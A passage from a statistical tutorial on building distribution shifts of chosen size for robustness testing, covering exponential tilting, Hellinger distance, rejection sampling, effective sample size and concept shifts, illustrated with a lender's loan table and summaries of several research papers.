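KL = τ · E_Q[s] − ln Z(τ)

The derivative of ln Z(τ) is E_Q[s], and the derivative of E_Q[s] is the variance of s under Q. The derivative of the divergence is therefore τ · Var_Q(s), which is never negative for positive τ. Li and colleagues use this fact in their search.

The Hellinger distance behaves in the same way. Averaging √w gives the affinity

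A(τ) = Z(τ/2) / √Z(τ)

and the slope of ln A is minus half the difference between the average score at τ and the average score at τ/2. Since the average score rises with τ, the affinity falls and the distance grows. The tester can then find τ by bisection:

1. Calculate the score of every row and check that fewer than 92.16% of the rows share the highest score. (Otherwise the target is out of reach, for the same reason as with a small class.)
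2. Start with a lower limit of τ = 0 and double an upper limit until its distance exceeds 0.2.
3. Calculate the distance at the midpoint of the two limits.
4. If it is below 0.2, make the midpoint the new lower limit; if it is above, make it the new upper limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the distance is as close to 0.2 as desired.

Each round halves the interval, so 20 rounds narrow it by a factor of about a million. Each round requires only a sum over the rows.

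Suppose the lender's records also show how many payments each borrower missed on earlier loans: none for 60% of borrowers, one for 25%, two for 10% and three for 5%. The tester uses that number as the score. At τ = 1 the distance is 0.364, which is too large. The next midpoints are 0.5 (distance 0.172), 0.75 (0.268), 0.625 (0.220) and 0.5625 (0.196), and the search converges to τ = 0.574. Searching over negative values of τ gives a shift of the same size towards more punctual borrowers.

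| Missed payments | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source distribution | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| H = 0.2 towards more missed payments (τ = 0.574) | 37% | 27% | 19% | 17% |
| H = 0.2 towards fewer missed payments (τ = −0.86) | 82% | 15% | 2% | 1% |

The strengths differ because most borrowers already have the lowest score, which limits how far the distribution can shift toward low scores. Reversing the sign of τ from 0.574 to −0.574 would give a distance of 0.15.

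### One target for three kinds of shift

Li and colleagues apply such a search to label, covariate and conditional shift, each with a target KL divergence of 0.1 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). For each shift, they draw a fresh pool of rows from a simulated causal model, calculate weights for the rows, and sample from the pool with replacement according to those weights. The three procedures differ only in the score.

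For label shift, Li and colleagues give each class a random score. For covariate shift, they standardise the inputs, choose a random point within their range, and use the negative distance to that point as the score, so the shifted data concentrate around it. For conditional shift, each class has its own random point, and they normalise the weights separately within each class because dividing all weights by one total would generally change the class frequencies too. They use a single τ for all classes and search for the value that brings the average of the within-class divergences to the wanted size. If the label is continuous, they divide it into ten bins and treat the bins as classes.

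As τ grows without bound, all the weight moves to the rows with the highest score. If n* of the n rows share that score, the divergence approaches but never exceeds ln(n/n*). Li and colleagues discard any shift whose limit is below the target and draw a new one. This happens when more than about 90.5% of the rows tie for the highest score. In a two-class table with 95% negatives, for example, the limit for a shift towards more negatives is 0.05 nats, so every label shift they keep makes the rare class more common. A tester who uses this rule should report how many shifts it removed and of what kind, because the remaining shifts are no longer a random sample of directions.

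Li and colleagues use these shifts to pretrain TAFFY, not to test robustness. TAFFY is a model that learns from simulated tables to make predictions on real ones. In half of the pretraining tasks, they combine rows from two to four differently shifted versions of one causal model. The labelled examples and the rows to be predicted contain these versions in the same proportions, so the two sets lack the mismatch that a robustness test needs. A robustness test would draw the labelled examples from P and shift only the rows to be predicted.

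A tester who wants to report a Hellinger distance should search for weights that give that distance instead of converting a KL target, because the conversion depends on the type of shift. At H = 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.152 nats for the label shift to 76.9% defaults, 0.163 for the shifted normal mean and 0.176 for the tilt towards missed payments. These differences are modest, but a score with a few extreme values would widen them.

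### Tilts of unreported size

Many studies set the tilt coefficient by hand and stop there. Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, estimate how often a model's prediction will be off by more than a stated margin. To test their method under covariate shift, they simulated two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and resampled the test rows with weights proportional to

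exp((β/100) · (ln X₂ − ln X₁))

They raised β from 0 to 200, a range they describe as mild to strong shift. As β grew, estimates that ignored the shift became too optimistic, while estimates that used the weights stayed conservative but varied more between trials. The order of the β values is informative, but β controls the shift without measuring its size. For a typical sample of 300 test rows, as in this experiment, β = 200 corresponds to a Hellinger distance of roughly 0.3.

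That figure can't be made exact because of a general hazard of tilting. At β = 200 the weight is proportional to (X₂/X₁)², which is very large when X₁ is close to 0. Singh and colleagues drew X₁ from a normal distribution with mean 70 and standard deviation 20, which rarely produces values near 0 but gives them positive density. The mean of 1/X₁ over positive values is therefore infinite, so for β of 100 or more, Z(τ) is infinite and can't be used to normalize the weights. The shifted distribution is then defined only on the sampled rows, and the size of the shift depends on the smallest X₁ among them. Using a bounded score, or capping the score at some limit, avoids the problem.

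Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, requires a finite normaliser explicitly and tilts inputs and responses jointly. The subject is conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of plausible answers meant to contain the true one at a fixed rate, here 90%. In the main simulation, an input u between −1 and 1 controls how noisy the response y is, another input is informative about the sign of y, and about 22% of the responses are positive. Choi makes the shifted distributions with weights proportional to

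exp(a·u + b·sign(y))

so that a favours noisy inputs and b favours positive responses. If only a differs from 0, this is a covariate shift, and if only b does, it is a label shift on the sign of y. If both do, then P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) all change, which is closer to what happens outside the laboratory than any pure shift.

Choi also set the coefficients by hand. The total variation distances in the study measure how well the method estimated the density ratio, not how far the data had shifted. The Hellinger distance is easy to calculate in this design because the input u is independent of the sign of y under P, so the joint affinity is the product of the affinities for u and for the sign.

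| a | b | Positive responses after the shift | Hellinger distance from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 48% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 48% | 0.28 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 75% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 75% | 0.43 |

By coincidence, the two mildest settings produce shifts almost exactly the size of the lender's. The two tilts in the last row contribute very unequally, since removing the tilt of the inputs would lower the distance only from 0.43 to 0.40. Under that combined shift, standard conformal prediction sets contained the true response 75.5% of the time instead of 90%. Anyone planning a similar study could choose a and b so that both tilts produce the same distance, then compare how much harm each does.

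### The choice of score

Bisection sets the size of the shift, and the score sets its direction. A score that depends only on the inputs leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, and one that depends only on the label leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. Rows with the same score get the same weight, so the make-up of each group of equal-score rows stays the same. If the lender tilts by missed payments, the distribution of incomes changes only to the extent that income is related to missed payments.

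The choice of score matters even for a single feature. If x is again standard normal, a shift of H = 0.2 with the score x moves the mean by 0.57 and leaves the standard deviation at 1. A shift of the same size with the score −x² leaves the mean at 0 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.66. A lender monitoring only average income would notice the first kind of shift but miss the second.

The choice of score matters more in a table with many columns. A score that uses one column concentrates the whole distance there, while the random points of Li and colleagues spread it over all columns. Spreading the distance suits pretraining, where the aim is variety. A tester who expects a particular change can base the score on it. The lender, for example, knows that the new district is poorer and can use income as the score. If the tester has no such expectation, it seems best to run several scores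 at the same distance and report the results separately, because a model may lose accuracy under one and gain it under another.

Knowing how the inputs will change isn't enough to determine the weights either. Choi proves that different joint tilts can produce the same distribution of inputs. In one example, two sets of coefficients yield the same input distribution, but wherever one makes a positive response 80% likely, the other makes it 20% likely. A tester who has only the incomes and missed payments of applicants in the new district could match them perfectly and still get the default rates backwards. The usual solution is to assume that P(Y|X) has not changed, but the inputs alone can't confirm this.

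### Mixing in other data

A shift can also come from adding rows, as in the mixtures of digits with original and reversed colours that Weber and colleagues made. If a share γ comes from P and the rest from a distribution without common support, the distance is √(1 − √γ). The reason is that on the support of P the density of the mixture is γp, so √(p · γp) = √γ · p, which integrates to √γ, and everywhere else p is 0. Solving for γ gives

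γ = (1 − H²)²

A shift of H = 0.1 requires 2.0% foreign data, H = 0.2 requires 7.8%, and H = 0.5 requires 43.8%. If the lender wants a shift of 0.2 made up entirely of students without income, 784 of the 10,000 rows must be such students.

At H = 0.2, the total variation is 0.078 for this mixture and 0.269 for the rise in defaults to 76.9%. Total variation limits how much a fixed model's error rate can change, so testers who compare the two kinds of shift at equal H can expect the mixture to affect accuracy less.

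A fixed model's expected error on the mixture is γ times its error on P plus 1 − γ times its error on the added data. Measuring those two errors is therefore enough to determine the expected error for every γ, and plotting the error at ten values of γ adds no information about that model. Similarly, under label shift, the error rate within each class determines the expected error for all class frequencies. This shortcut doesn't work for tilted inputs, because the model's error can vary with the score in any way.

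If the second distribution overlaps with P, the formula does not hold, and the distance cannot exceed that between P and the second distribution. The distance still grows as γ falls, so bisection still works if the tester can calculate the affinity. The affinity is easy to calculate if the second distribution is another weighting of the same table, such as one that keeps only the borrowers from a single region.

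### Shifts that no weights can reach

Almost any distance is possible in principle. Putting all the weight on one of 10,000 rows gives H = 0.995, but a test set made of copies of one loan would be useless, and usable rows run short long before that point. The practical limits depend on the tester's other requirements.

Ties in the score are one limit on the size of the shift. If a fraction f of the rows share the highest score, tilting towards them cannot produce a distance greater than √(1 − √f). In this table, 60% of borrowers have no missed payments, so the limit is 0.47, which is enough for a shift of 0.2. If 95% had no missed payments, the limit would be 0.16, and no tilt towards punctual borrowers could reach 0.2.

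A target can also be impossible to reach with a particular kind of shift. Suppose the tester wants 76.9% defaults in the shifted table, using a covariate shift that changes only the share of low-income borrowers. Low-income borrowers default 75% of the time, and a covariate shift leaves that rate unchanged, so even a table containing only low-income borrowers would have 75% defaults. Similarly, no weighting can raise an average above the highest value in the table.

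Finally, a search for τ can reach H = 0.2 by reweighting the existing rows even when the source lacks some cases, such as the students without income, so reaching the target doesn't show that those cases are covered. When the target can't be reached, the tester can choose another score or accept a smaller distance and report it. If the missing cases are the ones the lender is worried about, neither option will help, and the tester has to collect or generate new rows.

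## How does rejection sampling turn the weights into a dataset, and how much data does it use up?

The search gives the lender one weight for each of its 10,000 loans. For a label shift of H = 0.2, the weight is 1.54 for a default and 0.46 for a repaid loan. Some metrics accept weights directly, but a lot of software doesn't, and a tester may want an ordinary table to share. Rejection sampling makes such a table by discarding rows at random, with low-weight rows more likely to be discarded. This leaves a smaller test set, so the result is less precise.

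### The algorithm

1. Find M, the largest weight.
2. Draw a row from the source distribution.
3. Keep the row with probability w/M and otherwise discard it.
4. Return to step 2 until there are enough rows.

With a finite table, the tester goes through the rows once, so no row appears twice and the process ends when the table does.

The proof that the kept rows follow Q is short. The probability of drawing a point x and then keeping it is

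p(x) · w(x)/M = p(x) · q(x)/(p(x) · M) = q(x)/M

Summing q(x)/M over all x gives the probability of keeping a row, which is 1/M because q sums to 1. Dividing q(x)/M by 1/M gives q(x), so the kept rows have distribution Q. Each decision uses its own random number, so if the original rows are independent draws from P, the kept rows are independent draws from Q.

In the lender's table, M is 1.54. Defaults have the largest weight, so the tester keeps all 5,000. The tester keeps each repaid loan with probability 0.46/1.54, or 30%, which leaves about 1,504. The new table has about 6,504 rows, 65% of the original, and 76.9% of them are defaults.

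No other method of choosing distinct rows would keep more of them and still follow Q. Each row's chance of selection must be proportional to its weight, and the heaviest rows are already selected with probability 1. In this example, there are only 5,000 defaults and they must make up 76.9% of the sample, so it can have at most 6,504 rows.

### What a weighted table is worth

The tester could also keep all 10,000 loans and calculate a weighted accuracy, but this is less precise than an ordinary average over 10,000 rows because rows with large weights count for more. The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision as a number of rows.

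Suppose each row contributes a quantity with variance σ², such as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and that this variance is unrelated to the weights. The weighted average has variance σ² · Σw²/(Σw)². An ordinary average of m rows has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σw)²/Σw²

Dividing by n gives the square of the average weight over the average squared weight. The weights average 1, and their variance is the chi-square divergence of Q from P, so the average of w² is 1 + χ². Therefore

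effective sample size / n ≈ 1/(1 + χ²)

For the lender, χ² is 0.5376² = 0.289, and 1/1.289 is 0.776. The weighted table is therefore equivalent to about 7,760 equally weighted rows, over 1,200 more than rejection sampling keeps. Weighting always does at least as well as rejection sampling by this measure. No weight exceeds M, so w² is at most M·w, and averaging both sides shows that 1 + χ² is at most M.

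The gap can be much wider than it is for the lender. The next table shows both calculations for four shifts of H = 0.2 from 10,000 rows, using the tilts found earlier.

| Shift of H = 0.2 | Largest weight | Rows kept by rejection | Effective sample size if weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards fewer missed payments | 1.4 | 7,300 | 8,200 |
| Defaults raised to 76.9% | 1.5 | 6,500 | 7,800 |
| Towards more missed payments | 3.4 | 2,900 | 6,800 |
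| Mean of a normal feature moved by 0.57 | about 8 | about 1,300 | 7,200 |

The share of rows that rejection sampling keeps depends on the largest weight, so a few rows with extreme weights can leave a very small test set. Those rows barely affect the effective sample size, which depends on the average squared weight. The Hellinger distance determines neither quantity, so two shifts with the same distance can leave test sets of very different sizes.

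### Repeated rows and distinct rows

Many testers instead draw rows with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights. This can produce a table of any size, but some rows appear several times. If the lender draws 10,000 rows, they include only about 5,800 different loans, and 45% of the original defaults appear at least twice.

Repeated rows don't bias an average, but they make it look more precise than it is. An average over the weighted table has an error variance of σ²/7,760, and the random draw adds σ²/10,000, so the total is about what 4,400 independent rows would give. Suppose the model correctly predicts 80% of defaults and 80% of repaid loans. Software that treats the 10,000 draws as independent will give the accuracy a standard error of 0.40 percentage points, but the correct figure is 0.61.

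Repeated rows cause problems for some statistics. *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a test for whether any exact value has positive probability, which repeated rows would make fail even if every original value was unique. A nearest-neighbour method would have a similar problem if it found a copy of the row it was examining.

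Thams and colleagues wanted to apply any existing statistical test to a distribution from which they had no data. (They write Q for the source and P for the shifted distribution, so their formulas look inverted.) They draw m distinct rows, and the probability of each possible sequence is proportional to the product of its weights. The simplest way to do this is to draw m rows with replacement and start again if any row repeats. They prove that a test applied to the result has the same error rates in the limit as it would have on real data from the shifted distribution, on two conditions:

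- The average of w² is finite, which means the chi-square divergence is finite.
- As n grows, m also grows, but more slowly than √n.

Under the second condition, a sample would have roughly a hundred loans, the square root of 10,000, compared with 6,504 from rejection sampling. The condition describes how the sample size may increase as the table grows, so it sets no exact limit for a given table. Thams and colleagues consider it too strict in many cases, and with no shift at all, m could equal n. But they also prove that it can't be dropped in general. If m grows faster than √n and the weights are known only to have a finite average square, then in some cases a test ends up rejecting a true hypothesis every time. Rejection sampling avoids this restriction because its weights are bounded, and its yield grows in proportion to n.

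When m is too large, the sample shifts less than the weights specify, as the lender's table shows. Statistical packages usually draw distinct rows one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the weights of the remaining rows. As the defaults run out, later draws contain more and more repaid loans. A sample of 1,000 loans has 75.9% defaults, close to the target, but a sample of 5,000 has only 69.8%, and its distance from the source is 0.14 instead of 0.20. The scheme of Thams and colleagues would do worse at 5,000 rows, with about 65% defaults. A tester who sets the weights correctly but draws half the table without replacement will report a considerably larger shift than the one the model was tested on.

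To choose the sample size m, Thams and colleagues suggest drawing samples of increasing size, checking each with a goodness-of-fit test against the intended distribution, and using the largest size that passes. They simulated 10,000 rows from a linear model with normal noise and tested whether two variables were independent after a shift. At a nominal 5% level, the rate of false rejections stayed near 5% for m up to 100 and for moderately larger m, but rose well above 5% for much larger m. The sizes chosen by the goodness-of-fit check gave the independence test more power while keeping the rate at approximately 5%.

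For the lender's label shift, the four methods compare as follows.

| Method | Rows in the result | Different loans | Standard error of an accuracy of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.45 points |
| Rejection sampling | 6,504 | 6,504 | 0.50 points |
| 10,000 draws with replacement | 10,000 | 5,800 | 0.61 points |
| 100 distinct rows | 100 | 100 | 4.0 points |

Weighting is the best choice for accuracy, average loss and any other metric that is an average over single rows. Some metrics compare pairs of rows instead, such as the area under the ROC curve, which measures how often a model ranks a positive row above a negative one. When a tester needs actual rows and the weights have a modest upper limit, rejection sampling is the natural method. Drawing a small number of distinct rows is useful mainly when the weights have no upper limit.

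### Letting precision set the size of the shift

Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022), in *JAWS*, chose the loss of data first and adjusted the shift to produce it, rather than starting from a distance as above. They studied prediction intervals, which should contain the true value 90% of the time, on five public regression datasets of about 1,500 to 2,000 rows. In each dataset, they set aside 200 random rows for training and drew the test rows from the remainder with exponential tilting. They adjusted the tilt until the 200 training rows had an effective sample size of about 50, averaged over 1,000 random splits.

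Setting the effective sample size to one quarter of the original sample size fixes the size of the shift on the chi-square scale, because 1 + χ² ≈ 4 and so χ² is about 3 in every dataset. The tilt coefficient that produced this shift was 0.85 for measurements of aircraft-wing noise and 0.0000925 for a simulation of wave-energy machines. The coefficients differ because the inputs have different units.

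Fixing the effective sample size makes results comparably precise, but the shifts may still differ in size on other scales, such as Hellinger distance. If the score follows a normal distribution, χ² = 3 corresponds to a Hellinger distance of 0.40. A shift that keeps one quarter of the rows also has χ² = 3, but its Hellinger distance is 0.71.

Each test set contained half as many rows as were left after training. M is at least 1 + χ², which is 4 here, so at most a quarter of the remaining rows could form a sample of distinct rows with the intended distribution. The test sets must therefore contain repeats or fall short of the intended shift.

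Prinster and colleagues ran a control worth copying in other tests. On the wing-noise data, the average coverage of their weighted intervals stayed high as the shift grew, but coverage varied more between repetitions. Either the shift or the reduced effective sample size could have caused this. To find out which, they ran the unweighted version of the method on unshifted data, with the training set cut to the same effective sample size. The two distributions of coverage were almost the same, so the reduced effective sample size accounted for nearly all of the extra variation.

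The unweighted method fell below 90% coverage on the shifted wing-noise data, but it lost no coverage on the wave-energy data at any shift Prinster and colleagues tried. They conjecture that the results differ because tilting makes rare rows common, and rare rows aren't always hard to predict.

The lender could use the same approach to find the largest shift its table can support. Suppose it wants to estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence. That requires about 6,150 effective rows. Weighting leaves at least that many for label shifts up to H = 0.32, while a single rejection sample does so only up to H = 0.24.

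### When the largest weight has no limit

The algorithm requires a finite M, and many natural shifts don't have one. If x follows the standard normal distribution and the tester moves its mean by β, the density ratio is

w(x) = exp(βx − β²/2)

This grows without limit as x increases. Thams and colleagues note that distributions with unlimited range mostly have this problem, while those with finitely many values don't.

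A tester can use the largest weight in the table as M. The kept rows then follow the reweighted table exactly, though they are no longer exact draws from the shifted population. But the share of rows kept becomes erratic, because it depends on the most extreme row. For β = 0.57, the largest of 10,000 values is usually a little below 4, so M is about 8 and 13% of the rows are kept. With a million rows, the largest value is nearer 5, so M is about 14 and only 7% are kept.

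Capping the weights at 3 increases the number of rows kept out of 10,000 from about 1,300 to 3,300. The tester keeps every row whose weight exceeds 3 and keeps the others with probability w/3. The cap also displaces about 1% of the shifted distribution's probability, which changes Q slightly, so the tester should search for τ with the cap already in place to bring the distance back to 0.2.

Weighting and distinct draws can work with an unlimited w, but not with an infinite average of w². Thams and colleagues also tested this limit in a simulation that replaced the distribution of one variable with a normal distribution of adjustable standard deviation. The average of w² was finite only for standard deviations below √6, or about 2.45. Their test lost power as the standard deviation approached that value, and well above it the false-rejection rate no longer stayed at 5%. A tester who only looks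 at the effective sample size may miss this problem, because the formula gives a finite number for any table, and that number looks acceptable if the table happens to lack the rows that would have had enormous weights.

### Rare rows and missing rows

A shift towards a rare group makes the result depend on the few members of that group. In the lender's table, 500 borrowers had missed three payments. The tilt of H = 0.2 raises their share from 5% to 17%. Because they have the largest weight, rejection sampling keeps all of them, so a tester who draws ten shifted tables gets the same 500 people in each. If the model happens to do unusually well on them, all ten results will be too favourable.

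*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* illustrates this with census records used to predict income. The records contain few older Black people, so accuracy measured on that group was far from its true value. The paper argues that using rejection sampling to shift the whole table towards older people would give equally imprecise results. The problem is worst for large shifts, which put the most weight on the fewest rows.

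For groups with no rows at all, such as the students without income, there is nothing to keep.

### The distance in the sample

The weights set Q at a distance of 0.2, but the distance of a sample from Q will vary slightly around that. In the lender's label shift, this happens because the number of repaid loans that are kept varies by chance. In 95% of runs, that number is between about 1,440 and 1,567, so the share of defaults is between 76.1% and 77.6%, and the achieved distance is between 0.194 and 0.206. The tester can avoid this variation by drawing exactly 1,504 repaid loans.

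Other shifts don't have such a simple fix. For m independent rows in well-filled categories, the standard deviation of the achieved distance is approximately

√(2 − H²)/(4√m)

At H = 0.2 this is 0.35/√m. A sample of 2,900 rows will usually have a distance within 0.013 of the target. A sample of 100 rows can easily have a distance between 0.13 and 0.27, so at that size a sample drawn for H = 0.2 may be shifted more than one drawn for H = 0.25.

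Small samples also shift by chance. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, use these chance shifts to prepare a model for unknown ones. They draw many small samples uniformly from the training data and treat the differences between them as possible future shifts. They prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably come as close to the future distribution as desired, although nobody can tell in advance which one. The proof assumes that the future distribution has no support outside that of the training data and that the data fall into a finite number of bins.

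In their simulations, these samples had 20 rows. If the lender drew 20 loans uniformly from its table, the sample's distribution of missed payments would typically be about 0.17 away from the whole table's, almost as far as the planned shift. Without an unshifted sample of the same size for comparison, a tester could mistake the effect of having few rows for an effect of the shift.

### A procedure for testing and reporting

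The following procedure accounts for these sources of error. It assumes that the model never saw the table's rows in training.

1. Calculate M, the expected number of kept rows n/M, and the effective sample size. If they are too small for the precision needed, choose a smaller shift or find more data.
2. Draw a shifted sample by rejection. For a label shift, fix the number of rows in each class.
3. Draw a control sample of the same number of rows uniformly from the same table.
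4. Measure the distance of both samples from the source table, in the factor that was meant to change and in the one that was meant to stay fixed. Use the same bins and the same version of the Hellinger distance throughout.
5. Score the model on both samples and record the difference.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few hundred times and average the results.
7. For a confidence interval, draw 10,000 rows with replacement from the original table, solve for the weights again, and calculate the weighted accuracy minus the unweighted accuracy. Do this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

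Step 7 is necessary because the spread of the results in step 6 is too narrow to serve as a confidence interval. All of those samples come from one table and contain the same 5,000 defaults. If the model is right 80% of the time in each class, the accuracy varies between rejection samples with a standard deviation of only 0.20 points, while the standard error of a single sample is 0.50 points. Averaging over many samples removes the variation between them and lowers the standard error to 0.45 points, the same as for weighting. More repetitions can't reduce it further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited set of loans in the table.

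The report should state the target distance and the average and range of the achieved distances, next to the distances of the control samples. It should also give the score or class that the tester shifted, any cap on the weights, the number of rows kept, the effective sample size, and the number of repetitions. With 500 loans instead of 10,000, the lender would keep about 325 rows, and an accuracy of 80% would be uncertain by more than four points either way. Finding no significant loss of accuracy at H = 0.2 would then be very weak evidence that the model is robust.

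## How can a conditional distribution be changed by a chosen amount?

Suppose a recession makes borrowers at every income more likely to default. This is a concept shift. Selecting loans by income can't reproduce it, because all loans at a given income get the same weight, so their default rate doesn't change.

To change that rate, the weights must depend on the outcome as well as the income. A loan with income x and outcome y gets the weight

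w(x,y) = q(y|x)/p(y|x)

These weights average 1 within each income group, so the distribution of incomes doesn't change. They can only change how often an outcome occurs if it already occurs in the group. To introduce other outcomes, the tester has to change labels.

### The size of a concept shift

With P(X) fixed, the joint affinity is the average of the conditional affinities, as noted earlier, so

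H² = Σ p(x) · H²(P(·|x), Q(·|x))

Suppose the tester wants a joint distance of 0.2 and changes only the default rate of higher-income borrowers, who make up 60% of the table. Then 0.6 times the squared distance within that group must equal 0.04, so the affinity within the group is 0.933. The earlier formula for a two-class label shift, applied to the group's current default rate of 33.3%, gives a new rate of either 69.2% or 6.0%. To raise the rate to 69.2%, the tester gives higher-income defaulters a weight of 2.08, higher-income repayers 0.46 and everyone else 1. Rejection sampling with these weights keeps about 4,800 of the 10,000 loans.

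The formula averages squared distances. Averaging the distances themselves would give 0.155 here instead of 0.2.

If P(Y|X) changes only within a group that makes up a share m of all cases, the joint distance can't exceed √m, however drastic the change. Changing P(Y|X) for 1% of borrowers can therefore produce a distance of at most 0.1, and a concept shift of 0.2 has to affect at least 4% of them.

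### Changing every group at once

A recession would affect both income groups. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, change a conditional probability by adding a number δ to its log-odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, here 3 for low incomes and 0.5 for higher ones, and the log-odds are their logarithm. If η(x) stands for the source log-odds and y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, the weight is

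w(x,y) = exp(δy) · (1 + exp(η(x))) / (1 + exp(η(x) + δ))

This is exponential tilting with the label as the score, normalised separately at each x. The distance increases with δ, so bisection can again find the δ that gives a chosen distance. For the lender, δ = 1.28 gives H = 0.2 and multiplies the odds of default by 3.6 at both income levels. For positive δ, no weight exceeds exp(δ), so rejection sampling can use M = exp(δ).

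A label shift also multiplies the odds of default by the same factor at every income, but it changes the income distribution as well. Using a label shift to raise the default share to 76.9% also raises the share of low-income borrowers from 40% to 51%, while the log-odds shift leaves it at 40%.

Keeping the input distribution fixed depends on a good estimate of η(x). With two income groups, the tester can estimate it by counting, but a table with many columns requires a model that predicts probabilities. If that model ignored income and gave every borrower a 50% chance of default, the weights would be exactly those of a label shift, and the income distribution would change. The tester should therefore check that weighting has left P(X) unchanged. It also seems unwise to take the probabilities from the model under test, since its errors would then affect the shift used to test it.

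Another construction mixes two conditional distributions:

Q(y|x) = (1 − λ) · P(y|x) + λ · R(y|x)

R could hold the default rates of another country, or the lender's own rates with default and repayment swapped, in which case mixing is equivalent to flipping each outcome with probability λ. The distance grows with λ, so the tester can again search for the λ that gives the target distance. Webb and colleagues define a drift in which a new joint distribution gradually replaces an old one in this way. Mixing joint distributions gives a pure concept shift only if both have the same P(X). Otherwise P(X) changes too.

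These constructions lead to quite different default rates at the same distance:

| Concept shift of H = 0.2 | Default rate, low income | Default rate, higher income | Default share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source distribution | 75% | 33% | 50% |
| One rate edited by hand | 75% | 69% | 72% |
| 1.28 added to all log-odds | 92% | 64% | 75% |
| 68% of outcomes reversed at random | 41% | 56% | 50% |

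In the last row, a change of only 0.2 requires reversing two thirds of all outcomes because income predicts default only loosely, which leaves little of a relation to remove. If income determined the outcome with certainty, reversing 7.8% of the outcomes at random would be enough, the same share as in the mixture of digits with reversed colours.

A tester who relabels a wide table can overestimate the size of the shift. With many columns, nearly every row is unique and shows a single outcome. If the tester treats the table itself as the source distribution, every outcome looks certain, and randomly reversing 7.8% of outcomes appears to produce a shift of H = 0.2. If the outcome depends only on income, the distance for the population behind the table is about 0.025.

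### Weighting or relabelling

The tester can produce the same new default rates by weighting real loans or changing their recorded outcomes. To raise the higher-income rate to 69.2%, the tester would relabel about 2,150 of the 4,000 repaid loans in that group as defaults. Relabeling leaves every input unchanged and keeps all 10,000 rows, while rejection sampling keeps about 4,800.

However, 2,150 of the people now labeled as defaulters actually repaid. If real defaulters usually missed payments on earlier loans and these people did not, the link between missed payments and default weakens, which is a change the tester did not choose. Weighting by income and outcome instead changes P(X). It gives more weight to real defaulters, so missed payments become more common in the data even though the tester never specified a change to that column. To avoid both effects, the tester has to work with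 the default probability given all the columns.

Thams and colleagues describe the same problem in their main example, in which a model predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. A change in testing policy should alter the probability that a test is ordered given age and disease. If the tester instead alters the probability given disease alone, and keeps the distribution of everything else given disease and test order fixed, the distribution of patients' ages shifts too, which no change in testing policy could cause. Thams and colleagues need to model only the conditional distribution that shifts, so a tester can, for example, change how often a certain background occurs in photographs without modelling any pixels.

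They also explain why they bound δ rather than a distance alone. With no bound on the shift, the policy that raises the model's loss most is an absurd one: test every healthy patient and no sick ones. They construct a case where a limit stated as a share of the population (20%) still permits this policy. A shift with H = 0.2 isn't necessarily plausible either, so the default rates in the table above need the same scrutiny. A lender might accept 92% and 64% as the result of a severe recession, but it's hard to think of an event that would make higher earners default more often than the poor.

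### A generator with 243 cells

Webb and colleagues generated data streams with concept shifts of preset magnitude. Each row has five independent inputs, each with three possible values, giving 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or cells. They drew the probabilities of the three values from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1 and assigned each cell one of three classes at random. The inputs fully determine the label, so a perfect model would make no errors.

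To create a concept shift, they pick k cells at random and give each a different class. The distance between a cell's old and new class distributions is 0 if the cell is unchanged and 1 if it is changed, so the average over all 243 cells is k/243. A magnitude of 0.5 requires changing about 122 cells. To create a covariate shift, they keep each cell's class and use random sampling to search for new input probabilities at the desired distance from the old ones. They write that no closed-form solution exists.

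For each setting, they generated 100 of the 300,000-row streams described earlier. Thirteen learners predicted each row and then learned from its label. After a concept shift, error always jumped further when the magnitude was larger, but recovery followed three patterns:

- Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and one boosting method took longer to recover from larger shifts.
- Hoeffding trees, which grow a decision tree row by row as evidence for each split accumulates, took the same time to recover from shifts of every magnitude. So did two variants of them and a bagged ensemble.
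- For seven methods that detect drift or replace outdated parts of an ensemble, recovery time did not follow magnitude. One recovered much faster from a magnitude of 1.0 than from 0.5 or 0.75.

Perhaps a complete change is easier for the methods in the last group to notice, but Webb and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

Under covariate shift, the error of tree-based learners first jumped in proportion to the shift's magnitude, even though the correct class of each cell had not changed. Many of these learners then reached a lower final error under larger shifts, apparently because rare cells became common enough to learn. Learners built on Naive Bayes never fully recovered.

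Webb and colleagues repeated the covariate experiment for the Hoeffding tree with 1,000 streams and let the tree learn from a million rows after the shift. At the end, the tree's error was lower with a shift of magnitude 0.7 in 126 streams and lower without a shift in 75. The other 799 streams were tied, so the advantage of the shift is statistically clear but affects a minority of streams.

### What the magnitudes measure

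The magnitude of a concept shift in this generator is the share of cells that changed, not the share of cases affected. Under the joint formula above, H² is the total probability of the changed cells, and the cells are far from equally likely. If a tester changes 10 cells to aim for H² = 0.04, or H = 0.2, those cells contain about 4% of cases on average. The standard deviation between streams is 3.3 percentage points, so the change may affect almost no cases in one stream and a tenth of them in another.

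Webb and colleagues chose the cells at random, so the two shares agree on average, and the order of their averaged learning curves is probably unaffected. A single stream can still be badly mislabelled. An easy fix is to go through the cells in random order and change their classes until the probabilities of the changed cells add up to the wanted H². Webb and colleagues also cite an older measure, the drift rate of Bartlett and colleagues (2000), which is the probability that the old and new rules disagree. It equals H² when the labels have no noise and P(X) is fixed.

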